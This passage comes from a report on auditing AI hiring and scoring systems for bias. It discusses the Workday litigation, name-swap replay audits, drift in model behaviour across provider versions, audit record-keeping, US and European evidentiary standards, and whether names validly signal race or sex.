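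The pymetrics records support the case for studying deployed systems in two ways. First, group disparities appeared among real applicants even though pymetrics had tried to remove them from each model before clients used it. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, found that the company had trained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact. Second, the models scored game results rather than résumés, so an auditor who changed applicants' names would have found no effect.

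Models from the same vendor also tended to reject the same people. Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, 4 percent were not recommended for any, more than if the decisions were independent. The researchers found no such excess in Kline, Rose and Walters' data on 108 large companies. Detecting this pattern requires records that follow people across employers.

About 60 percent of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not report their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the disparities as a result, although people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't. They also had data on the tool's recommendations, not on final hiring decisions. In their summary for Stanford HAI, they write that such tools "increase racial bias." The study did not establish an increase, because it did not compare the same jobs with and without the tool.

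### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software now involves a dispute over what counts as one system. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring platform, and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in federal court in California. The EEOC supported him against an early attempt to dismiss the case, relying on guidance it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

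In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In 2026 she held that the federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In June she let claims under California law proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that by September the plaintiffs were also seeking a class action on behalf of Black and other protected applicants.

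Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10, 2026, in which Workday asked Lin to refuse the class action and break up the age group. The plaintiffs challenge three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, one measures how well an application fits an opening, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built the features from different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says it made none of the hiring decisions and there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

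Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the hearing is set for March 9, 2027. Lin has not yet decided whether any of the tools discriminate.

The argument for testing deployed systems can be useful to a defendant, and Workday is making a version of it. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. If every configuration is a separate system, the plaintiffs may have to prove their case one employer at a time, using records that Workday and its customers hold.

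An expert with access could test whether the configurations matter by running the same set of applications through several customers' settings. If older applicants lost about the same number of points under all of them, the configurations would be a poor reason to treat the systems as different. If the gap appeared under only a few, Workday's objection would be much stronger.

### What outcome records cannot show

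Records of real decisions show that groups fared differently, but not why. Black applicants may have advanced less often because the scorer marked them down for their names, because fewer of them had a required license, or because the employer advertised in different places for different jobs. Only the first is disparate treatment, the one kind of claim that federal agencies still bring, so a low impact ratio gives them little more than a reason to investigate.

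An impact ratio near 1.0 can also be misleading. Suppose the Black applicants for a job are better qualified and, without bias, would score six points higher on average than the white applicants. If the scorer deducts six points from every résumé with a Black-associated name, the two groups may advance at the same rate. The impact ratio would then be about 1.0 despite the deduction.

Gaebler and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a language model rate real job applications from 1 to 5. When they counted only applicants who scored 5 as selected, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When they also counted those who scored 4, white applicants did better. When they added those who scored 3, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but even precise ones would not have shown whether the model was biased or the applicants had different qualifications.

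### Replaying real applications under changed names

To separate those explanations, Gaebler and colleagues fed the applications back to the model under different names. This method uses real applicants, as critics of laboratory prompts ask, and adds the controlled change that outcome records lack.

The researchers obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed. Of these applicants, 67 percent were women and 45 percent were Black. The researchers created eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, for a total of 6,408. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced colleges that might reveal race or gender with one of three large Texas universities. When they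 asked the models to identify the applicants' race and gender, the rate at which the answers matched the intended ones was usually above 90 percent.

The eight models they tested, all long superseded, generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The racial differences were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, told the model to follow EEOC guidance, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

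They warned that their results might not apply to another task or another pool of applicants, because other studies had found disparities in the opposite direction. They also noted that a system that deleted names before scoring would pass a name test but could still penalize people through other clues. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the Texas applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and models could still often infer both from what was left.

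As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use an algorithm to evaluate applicants, so they built a scoring system themselves and ran real applications through it. An auditor would have to run an employer's applications through the system that employer actually uses to fully answer the objection to laboratory prompts.

Such a replay could divide a gap in outcomes into parts. Suppose 52 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants advance. The auditor reruns the Black applicants' files with white-associated names, changes nothing else, and 44 percent advance. Changing the names has closed 4 points of the 12-point gap. The other 8 points come from something else in the files, which could be experience or another clue to race, such as a college. An employer might be able to justify the 8 points, but it would have trouble justifying the 4 points that come from the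 names.

Replays are practical for many automated tools. At the request of Bommasani and colleagues, Pymetrics reran a sample of past applicants through 495 of its models and recovered results for 939 of those applicants.

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup propose a cheaper way to test applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to sort and rank applications. They had language models write 100 résumés without personal details and then produce nine variations of each. Because some candidates suited the job and others didn't, an auditor can catch a system that promotes unqualified people from a favored group, as well as one that demotes qualified people from another.

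Scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' limits for every variation. Two of the nine measures, average change in rank and ranking quality, produced borderline results. One of those results came from the neutral résumés, which had no changed traits, so it can't indicate discrimination. The researchers conclude that auditors should use several measures instead of one overall score.

Three features of the design limit what it could find:

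- The résumés were artificial, and the researchers built a ranker to stand in for a commercial one.
- Most variations changed several traits together. One turned a young man who lived nearby and spoke only French into an older woman who lived far away and also spoke English, so nobody could attribute a lower score to her age or her sex.
- The candidates in each variation competed only against each other. If the ranker deducted the same number of points from all of them, their order would stay the same and so would the shortlist. Only the scores would reveal the penalty.

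A real employer ranks all applicants together, so a replay should change one applicant's name at a time and leave the rest of the pool unchanged.

The ManpowerGroup system also shows why the auditor has to test the whole process. A language model first condensed each résumé into fields such as role, skills and education, and the ranker received only that summary. This step would normally remove the name. An auditor who typed names directly into the ranker might find a gap that no applicant would experience. She could also miss a real one if the first model summarized the same career less favorably under some names.

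### How long a result describes the system

A replay shows how the employer's system behaved on the day of the test. Many employers rent a language model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google, and the provider can change or retire it. In New York City, employers can rely on a bias audit for up to a year, and the model could change in that time.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether results last that long. A model read a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The 216 profiles varied by the founder's gender, origin and university, and each run tested one model on every profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and tested them or their successors in September and October 2026, making 248,400 calls over 13 months.

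Only one of the original four was still available by the same route a year later.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice the provider's policy promises | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available, with a changed pattern of results; shutdown set for January 14, 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Shut down June 1, 2026 | None for stable models | About 3.5 months |
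| Mistral Large 2411 (Mistral) | Retired May 31, 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, through the host Together AI | Withdrawn from the service Facchini used on May 14, 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only |

Facchini requested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in 2025 and again a year later. In 2025 the model gave founders with French names more money than founders with white American names, by 0.30 standard deviations. A year later that difference was gone, and the model's preference for graduates of elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. No single change was statistically significant once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and for testing nine effects at once, but the nine effects together changed significantly (p = 0.005). This is reasonable evidence that the model's overall pattern shifted, but weak evidence that its treatment of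 any one group did.

The study's main effect, a preference for elite universities, appeared in all 16 runs of the standard pitch, across five providers. University background is not a protected trait, but a preference for women founders, which is more relevant to discrimination law, also appeared in every run and ranged from 0.07 to 0.54 standard deviations. Facchini concludes that a whole class of models can share a bias, although an audit result applies to only one model on one date, and suggests auditing successive models together. That would help a regulator decide where to look, but a court could not use it to determine how large the effect was in a particular employer's system, and the French result suggests that some effects don't carry over at all.

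A bias can also move to a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave the elite-university founders it funded about €30,000 more than the others it funded. In its successor, that gap fell to about €9,000, but the gap in how often the two groups received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who measured only the amounts awarded to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

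Facchini describes audit evidence as expiring, which fits a compliance certificate better than a lawsuit. A lawsuit concerns past decisions, and an audit from September 2025 is still good evidence about an applicant whom the same system rejected that month. Problems arise when the test and the decision are far apart in time. Applicants usually complain after they are rejected, and by the time an expert gets access, the model may have changed or disappeared.

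### The records an audit needs

Once a provider retires a model, nobody can repeat the test, and the auditor's records are all that remain. Facchini's experience shows what they should include:

- The date and time of each call, so that a court can compare them with the date of the decision in dispute.
- The exact model version, both as the auditor requested it and as the provider reported it. The 2025 calls didn't record the provider's report. Billing records support the identity of three of the models, but none survive for GPT-4.1, so its identity rests on the program that made the calls.
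- The settings, including any that the provider chose by default.
- The full text that the model received, with the employer's instructions. Facchini had saved the 2025 prompts and could show that the 2026 ones were identical, which ruled out a change in the test itself.
- Every response in full, including those in the wrong format. There were 251 of these, and for one model they were concentrated among certain kinds of founder. Discarding them would have exaggerated the model's bias.

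For a hiring system, the auditor also needs the original application, any summary the software made of it, the cut-off score and what the recruiter did next. Without these, she can show that a name changed the score but not that it changed who got an interview.

An employer is better placed than an outside auditor to keep such records, because it can log each decision as it happens. Facchini recommends that organizations use a fixed model version where they can and record which model answered each request. A 2026 proposal by Rai, Tian and Xue, which Facchini cites, would add a log of every change to the data, model or decision rules that could affect fairness. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to give independent researchers more ways to study hiring algorithms.

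Employers have mixed incentives to cooperate. DLA Piper advises them to keep an inventory of their tools, their audits and results, and their notices to candidates. It also suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a client withhold the review from an opponent. A complete log could help show whether an employer discriminated, so an employer that expects trouble has little reason to keep one voluntarily. Regulators who want to judge deployed systems by their records will probably have to require employers to keep those records.

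### Re-auditing when the model changes

Facchini proposes that organizations repeat an audit whenever the model changes, instead of on a fixed schedule. This works when a provider announces a replacement and someone reads the announcement. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still worked, and Google disclosed the switch in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

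The rule would have failed for GPT-4.1. Its name and version stayed the same, and OpenAI announced no replacement before Facchini found the changed pattern in September 2026. The first event that would have triggered a new audit was the shutdown notice, a month later. OpenAI says in its documentation that it alters its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change a model's output, but it gives no dates. A yearly audit would have caught this change, though possibly up to a year late.

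An employer needs both approaches. It should run a full audit when the provider announces a new model, and also when it changes its own instructions or cut-off. Between audits, it could replay a small, fixed set of applications every few weeks and check whether the results change by more than they usually vary between identical runs. Facchini's October results suggest that testing every few weeks is not too often. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, while the provider reported the same model name throughout. But Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so can't say whether this was a lasting change or ordinary fluctuation.

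An employer can avoid most of this uncertainty by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. The employer then decides when the model changes and can keep a copy of the version that scored each applicant. If someone sues two years later, an expert can run the application through that same version.

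## The case for a standard that rises with the stage of the proceeding

An expert can rerun an old application only if the lawsuit lasts long enough for a judge to order access to the system. A rejected applicant has no such access when she files her complaint, and if courts required a test of the deployed system at that stage, very few cases would begin. Supporters of a rising standard conclude that no single requirement suits every use of an audit. They would let a rough result justify further investigation and require stronger evidence as the consequences for the defendant grow. American civil procedure already has thresholds that rise in roughly this way, so the argument is mostly about what a paired-prompt audit can contribute at each one.

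### Opening an investigation and finding reasonable cause

The EEOC investigates when a worker files a sworn charge describing what happened or when one of its commissioners files a charge, and neither has to prove discrimination first. A few dozen prompt pairs, run on a publicly available product or even on a bare model, are a reasonable basis for deciding which vendor to question.

A single pair has already helped start a case about hiring software. In a 2022 complaint, the EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, rejected a woman over 55, then offered her an interview when she applied again the next day with a later date of birth and otherwise identical information. The company settled for $365,000. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) calls this the EEOC's first AI settlement. The EEOC had alleged that the software automatically rejected applicants above a fixed age,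 and one pair reveals much more about a fixed rule than about a language model whose scores vary from run to run.

After investigating, the EEOC decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe the charge is true. If so, it tries to negotiate a settlement and, if that fails, can sue a private employer. HUD decides whether the facts are strong enough to justify a federal lawsuit. An outside audit alone should rarely be enough to meet these thresholds, because by then the agency has had a chance to demand the employer's instructions, cut-off scores and logs, and to run the pairs on the real system. HUD and the Justice Department tested Meta's ad delivery algorithms themselves during a housing investigation, according to the Equal Rights Center's *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025). The Justice Department sued in June 2022, and Meta settled.

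### A plausible complaint

A plaintiff usually faces a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the complaint fails even if its factual allegations are true. Federal courts ask whether those allegations make the claim plausible, not just conceivable. A bare assertion that an algorithm is biased would not be enough.

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, relied on outside audits to meet a similar standard in the local court. The group alleged that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward white users. The Lawyers' Committee's *New Lawsuit Challenges Big Tech Firm Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* describes a study, cited in the suit, in which researchers submitted pairs of ads, one for each kind of college.

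The complaint also summarizes earlier experiments. In a 2019 experiment, researchers gave several job ads the same target audience. Facebook showed the lumber jobs to an audience that was 72 percent white and the taxi jobs to one that was 75 percent Black. In a 2022 study, researchers changed only the person pictured in an ad and targeted equal numbers of Black and white users. Ads picturing Black people went to Black users more often than ads picturing white people did, whether the images were stock photos, computer-generated faces or part of real job ads. Of these experiments, the 2022 study most resembles a paired-prompt audit, because the researchers varied one cue and had no access to Meta's code.

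Judge Yvonne Williams let the case proceed in July 2025. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* accepts the allegations as true, as the rules require, and does not consider whether the studies were sound. The ruling shows that a complaint built on outside audits can survive a motion to dismiss, but it does not establish how much those audits would prove at trial.

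A complaint about a résumé scorer also needs to link the audit to the employer. The applicant should be able to name the product the employer used and say how large a gap the auditor found in that product or its underlying model, and over how many runs.

### Needing evidence to get access, and access to get evidence

After a complaint survives, the case enters discovery, where Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand information that is relevant to the claims and proportional to the needs of the case. Discovery is the claimant's main chance to obtain the employer's actual prompt. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" that often stops her, in which she can't justify a request for access without evidence about the system and can't get that evidence without access. The paper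 attributes the problem to seven things that developers have and claimants usually lack: the model, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure.

Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence for criminal trials. They found 24 proceedings in which defendants sought its source code, and courts refused in 21. One of the exceptions was *State v. Pickett* (2021), in New Jersey, where the defendant pointed to a different program that used the same general method. Experts who examined that program's code had found a design choice that the documentation did not show and that overstated the likelihood of guilt. A paired-prompt audit could be used in a similar way. A gap in the bare model is weak evidence about an employer's scorer, but a good reason to let an expert examine that scorer.

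Stewart surveyed 168 cases over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among resolved cases, claimants succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 when they had none. Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly explain this association. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Plaintiffs with specific claims would probably do better regardless of access. Settlements of $50,000 or more counted as successes, so the figures don't show how often anyone proved discrimination.

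Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges deciding whether to grant access:

- **Need.** The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her claim, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the defendant has.
- **Proportion.** The judge works out the minimum access that would let her reproduce the elements of her claim, and uses it as a baseline for judging what she requested.
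- **Alternatives.** The defendant can offer a substitute, such as a neutral expert or a secure test environment, if it works equally well for what she needs to prove and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk.

The proportion step favors the request if

requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

The benefit is the amount the claimant would have to spend to recreate the access herself. The risk is the defendant's potential loss, weighted by its likelihood. The figures below are invented to illustrate a suit over a résumé scorer.

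| Access | Benefit to claimant | Risk to defendant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: running prompts on the scorer, with the employer's instructions and a sample of anonymized applications | $300,000 | $30,000 | 10 |
| Baseline plus two years of score logs | $480,000 | $40,000 | 12 |
| Source code and all personnel files | $900,000 | $450,000 | 2 |
| The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior | $50 million | $2 million | 25 |

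The request for score logs passes and the request for source code fails, which seems sensible. Cen and colleagues expect a request for the weights to fail too, but under their own definition of benefit that request could easily pass, because a large model costs so much to recreate. Only the alternatives step would then protect the developer. Judges would also struggle to put credible dollar figures on any of this. The baseline is the more useful part of the proposal, because it gives a claimant some access without giving her full access.

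In a hiring example, the researchers imagine an applicant who wants to run paired applications through the employer's system. The employer might say that the version has changed or that the vendor controls the system, and offer an analysis of past applications instead. The test implies that an audit made from outside only has to make the claim credible, because an applicant who could already prove it would not need access. An employer who objects that the auditor used the wrong instructions also gives the judge a reason to order disclosure of the right ones.

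Stewart would let anyone harmed by an algorithm test it before suing. They could submit modified inputs and see whether the outcome changed, without seeing how the model works inside. This would remove much of the circularity, but Stewart acknowledges that it would need new legislation wherever existing enforcement rules offer no basis for it.

### The prima facie case and the employer's explanation

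Many disparate-treatment plaintiffs have only circumstantial evidence. Their cases usually follow *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), which the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) described in *Ames* as the traditional framework for such claims. A rejected applicant must first make a prima facie case, meaning she presents enough evidence to require an answer from the employer. She typically does this by showing that she was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and that it kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her, but it doesn't have to persuade the judge that the reason is true. Finally, the applicant must show that the reason is a pretext for discrimination.

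A real applicant can usually make the prima facie case without a prompt pair, but a pair becomes valuable once the employer explains its decision. Suppose the employer says that Jalen Washington, now a real applicant, scored poorly because he had little experience. An expert can rerun his application with the same experience under other names. If the score consistently rises under white-associated names, experience doesn't fully explain his low score.

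Pretext doesn't fit software well, because the employer may sincerely believe its explanation and be right about most of the lost points. Since 1991, Title VII has also made an employer liable when race was a motivating factor alongside legitimate ones. If the employer proves that it would have rejected the applicant anyway, the applicant can't recover damages or get the job. A court would still have to decide whether a scorer's response to a name counts as one of the employer's motives.

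Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch think the pretext requirement demands more than Title VII does, according to Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test*. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026) reports that the full Court declined to revisit the pretext framework in January 2026. The Court declined again in May. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts* reports that some lower-court judges now weigh all the evidence together, while others still insist on pretext. Prompt pairs would help a plaintiff more before a judge who weighs all the evidence together, because they could support the claim even if the employer's explanation were partly true.

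### Liability and less discriminatory alternatives

To win, the plaintiff must prove discrimination by a preponderance of the evidence. By then she has had discovery, so a judge can fairly expect paired prompts run on the deployed system, with real applications and the employer's own cut-off. She will generally need an expert who satisfies Rule 702, and she will generally need evidence besides the audit of what the employer knew or intended.

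In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff's hardest step is often the last, identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, point out that this seems to require her to train a competing model, although she has less money, data and expertise than the company she is suing.

The researchers suggest showing that a better model exists without building it. Every possible model can be plotted by its error and by the gap between groups in how often it selects people. The best trade-offs form a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model well above the curve could have a smaller gap with no loss of accuracy. The researchers derived a formula for an upper bound on this curve. A claimant could fit the formula by training as few as seven small models, then extend it to a model as large as the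 employer's. She would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the developer used.

The method is still far from ready for court. The researchers tested it only on synthetic data, with one measure of fairness and one of performance. The employer must also have refused the alternative, so someone must first have offered it the model.

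For a scorer built on a language model, a simpler alternative may be to change its instructions. The plaintiff could propose new wording, run both versions on the same applications and compare who advances. But instructions that close the gap between names may do little to reduce disparate impact. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and similar clues barely changed the impact ratios.

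### The European burden shift

European law sets a lower threshold for making the defendant answer but requires a stronger answer. Under Directive 2000/43/EC, on racial and ethnic discrimination, a claimant in a civil case first establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that it did not discriminate. French Business Law's *Article L1134-1 of the French Labour Code* gives the French version, which requires the employer to justify its decision with objective factors unrelated to discrimination. Once the presumption arises, a European employer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, whereas an American employer only has to offer a reason and the worker still carries the burden of persuasion.

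The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, applied a presumption of this kind to an algorithm in February 2025. The campaign group Global Witness had placed real job ads on Facebook in the Netherlands and five other countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Facebook showed 90.9 percent of the ads for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, to men, and 78.6 percent of the ads for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, to women. Meta could not rebut the presumption of discrimination. Dotto's (2025) *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that the institute found indirect sex discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

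Global Witness varied the job and measured who saw the ad, so its tests did not use matched pairs. The ruling still supports using outside tests of an automated system to shift the burden, since Meta held the data it could have used to respond. But the institute's opinions are not legally binding, and a court might have required more evidence.

France has the most explicit law on tests as evidence. In 2001 an appeals court in Montpellier refused to consider a test because no police officer or bailiff had supervised it. The country's highest court reversed that approach in 2002, holding that judges could not exclude a test as unfair. Parliament confirmed this in 2006 in article 225-3-1 of the Penal Code, under which discrimination is an offense even if the victim asked for the job, home or service only to expose it, provided the conduct is proved. A 2017 law recognized tests in civil cases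 too.

*Proposition de loi visant à lutter contre les discriminations* (Ferracci, 2023), a parliamentary working paper on an anti-discrimination bill, reports that French courts find tests admissible and useful but rarely sufficient. The courts usually want other evidence of intent, and defendants often attack the method. Under a 2006 justice ministry circular, the comparison person may be fictitious but the victim must be real. An audit that invents both Greg Baker and Jalen Washington therefore could not support a criminal conviction by itself. A real applicant who compared her own result with an invented twin's would meet the requirement.

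### Objections to a low entry threshold

Defendants worry that a low threshold rewards weak or selective audits. Suppose 5 percent of small audits of a fair scorer show an impressive gap by chance. An auditor who runs 20 independent audits then has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one such gap. If she attaches only that audit to a complaint, the judge has to accept it as true at that stage. The employer may then settle because discovery would cost more than the claim.

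The best reply is to require disclosure of every test run, including those with models, cues and wordings that produced no disparity. One striking result out of 20 is about what chance would produce, and a judge or regulator who knows the total can discount it. Software can log every run, so the requirement adds little work for an honest auditor. But American procedure doesn't reliably produce this disclosure. Lawyers can hire a consulting expert who never testifies, and the other side ordinarily can't discover that expert's work. Agencies could make a full log a condition of relying on an outside audit, and judges could ask for one before ordering expensive discovery.

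Judges can also reduce settlement pressure by limiting discovery at first. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment discrimination case, the court ordered a search of a sample of backup tapes before deciding whether the rest should be restored, and made the plaintiff pay part of the cost. A judge could likewise order a few hundred paired runs on the employer's system before allowing broader discovery.

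But defendants can misuse this approach, because a small first phase is fair only if it tests the disputed behavior. In a case over UnitedHealth's use of an algorithm in coverage decisions, the company proposed limiting the first phase to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The judge refused, partly because the plaintiffs might have had to go through discovery twice.

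Another objection is that regulators may treat a screening result as a finding. Under the French bill that Ferracci describes, if a statistical test suggested discrimination, the organization would have to negotiate an agreement or adopt a corrective plan, normally within six months. If the response was inadequate, the government could publish the result and eventually impose a fine of up to 0.5 percent of payroll. No court would first have to find that anyone had suffered discrimination. The bill included some protections, such as a committee with employer representatives that would approve the test method in advance. A regulator that attaches penalties to a screening test should also have to repeat the test on the deployed system and let the organization challenge the result.

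A rising standard also assumes that someone can run a better test before trial. If the provider retires the model first, a quick audit meant only to prompt an investigation may be the best evidence left. Auditors can start with few pairs, but they should from the first run keep records good enough for a trial.

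## Whether changing a name isolates race or sex

Even complete records showing that a scorer returned 82 for Greg Baker and 76 for Jalen Washington can't establish that race caused the difference, because the names differ in other ways too. A name can suggest an applicant's class, age, religion or country of origin, and some names are so rare that they seldom appear in a model's training data. If a scorer deducts points for any unusual name, an auditor who compares a common white name with a rare Black one will wrongly attribute the deduction to race.

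### What people read into a name

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various first names. Respondents typed their own answers and could say "none." Gaddis chose the names from New York birth records, which allowed comparisons between names that are equally likely to belong to children of Black mothers but differ in class. About 92 percent of children named DaQuan have Black mothers, as do about 92 percent of those named Jabari. But 57 percent of the mothers who chose Jabari had at least some college education, compared with 13 percent of those who chose DaQuan.

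Respondents identified Black first names as Black 92 percent of the time when the names were typically given by the least educated mothers, but only 60 percent of the time when they were typically given by the most educated. Across all Black first names, the rate was 75 percent with no surname, 82.5 percent with a typically Black surname and 66.5 percent with a typically white one. Highly educated Black mothers are more likely to name a child Jalen, so the name is a fairly weak cue by itself. Adding the surname Washington strengthens the cue, since about 90 percent of Americans with that surname were Black in the 2000 census.

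The names that signal race most clearly also tend to signal low social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected about 152,000 judgments of 1,000 full names. On average, respondents thought people with Black names were less educated and poorer than people with white or Asian names, and ranked people with Hispanic names lower still. Stating the person's degree did not close the gap in perceived class between Black and white names, although the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League college. A résumé also states education, so it probably reduces guessing about class but doesn't eliminate it.

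It is less clear whether these impressions change decisions. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported little evidence that employers inferred class from names. Crabtree and colleagues also cite experiments in which signals of class did not influence the people studied.

Changing a name to signal a different race can also change the age it suggests. Johfre (2020) found that most of 228 American first names strongly suggested an age, and that people were much more likely to read older-sounding names as white than as Black. Lists compiled only to signal race can also signal religion and national origin. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used three such lists. One included Shlomo, Mordechai and Niels as names for white men, and another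 included Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad as names for Black men. A difference between a model's responses to Shlomo and Mohammad might have little to do with race.

Even a well-chosen name represents only some members of a group. Of Black children born in New York from 1994 to 2012, 19 percent received a name more common among Black mothers than white ones. A test that uses distinctively Black names therefore reveals little about how a scorer treats a Black applicant called Joshua or Ashley.

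### Pretesting and using more names

An auditor can pretest names by asking people what each one suggests. Gaddis found 89 correspondence tests since 1970 that used names to signal race, but fewer than one in five had pretested the names, and more than a third had reused names from earlier work. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) made pretesting easier by publishing ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and ratings of 336 names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The perceived characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. Gaddis later called the problem severe in *Signaling Class* (2023) and offered seven recommendations for choosing names.

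At least one court has excluded evidence because nobody had validated how the researchers identified ethnicity. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes the Justice Department's lawsuit against a North Carolina sheriff over traffic stops. The department's expert stationed two observers beside roads to count the drivers who looked Hispanic. In 2015 the judge excluded the study under *Daubert* because the expert could not say what standard the observers had used. An auditor who chose names because they sounded Black to her could be challenged on the same ground.

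Using several names per group reduces the influence of any single name. Say that each name has a quirk of its own that moves the score up or down, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With k names in each group, the quirks alone give the gap between the groups a standard deviation of

3 × √(2/k)

That is 4.2 points with one name per group and 1.3 points with ten. A six-point gap between Greg and Jalen is weak evidence about Black and white names in general, and running the same two names a thousand times would not help. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that the names share. If all ten Black names suggest a lower class than all ten white names, comparing the averages will still mix class with race.

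To check for class, the auditor can add white names that are more common among children of less educated mothers, such as Irvin or Jordy. If these names score about 81, class explains little of the gap between 82 and 76, but if they score 76, class could explain all of it. The auditor can check for rarity in the same way by adding rare white names.

### When cues for the same group disagree

Names are only one way to signal race or sex. Tonneau and colleagues tested whether other cues would lead an auditor to the same conclusion. They wrote 14,440 questions in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether some treatment is illegal. Race and sex should not affect any of the answers. The researchers then signaled the user's identity in four ways:

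- a first name in a line presented as the model's saved memory;
- a similar line stating the user's race or sex;
- earlier chatbot conversations with real people from the group;
- for race only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. A native speaker checked the translations.

The researchers ran the resulting 14.8 million prompts on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded. For each model and type of question, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue gave a ratio above 1 and another gave a ratio below 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02 depending on the cue. Cues for sex also gave opposite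 results in eight of the nine combinations.

All the ratios for race fell between 0.92 and 1.08, so the differences on which the cues conflicted were fairly small. A conclusion drawn from one cue differed from the majority of cues 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for sex. These percentages include cases where one cue showed a difference and the majority showed none, or the reverse, so the researchers overstate the problem when they say that an audit with a single cue would get the direction wrong that often. The majority is also not necessarily right. Three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names, which helps explain why results from names rarely differed from the majority.

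Most of the name cue's effect evidently came from adding any name at all. Across the questions, the changes caused by one list of Black names had a correlation of about 0.99 with the changes caused by another, but the correlation between the changes caused by Black names and white names was also about 0.99. The agreement between the lists of Black names is therefore little evidence that they isolated the effect of race.

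### When the model does not register the cue

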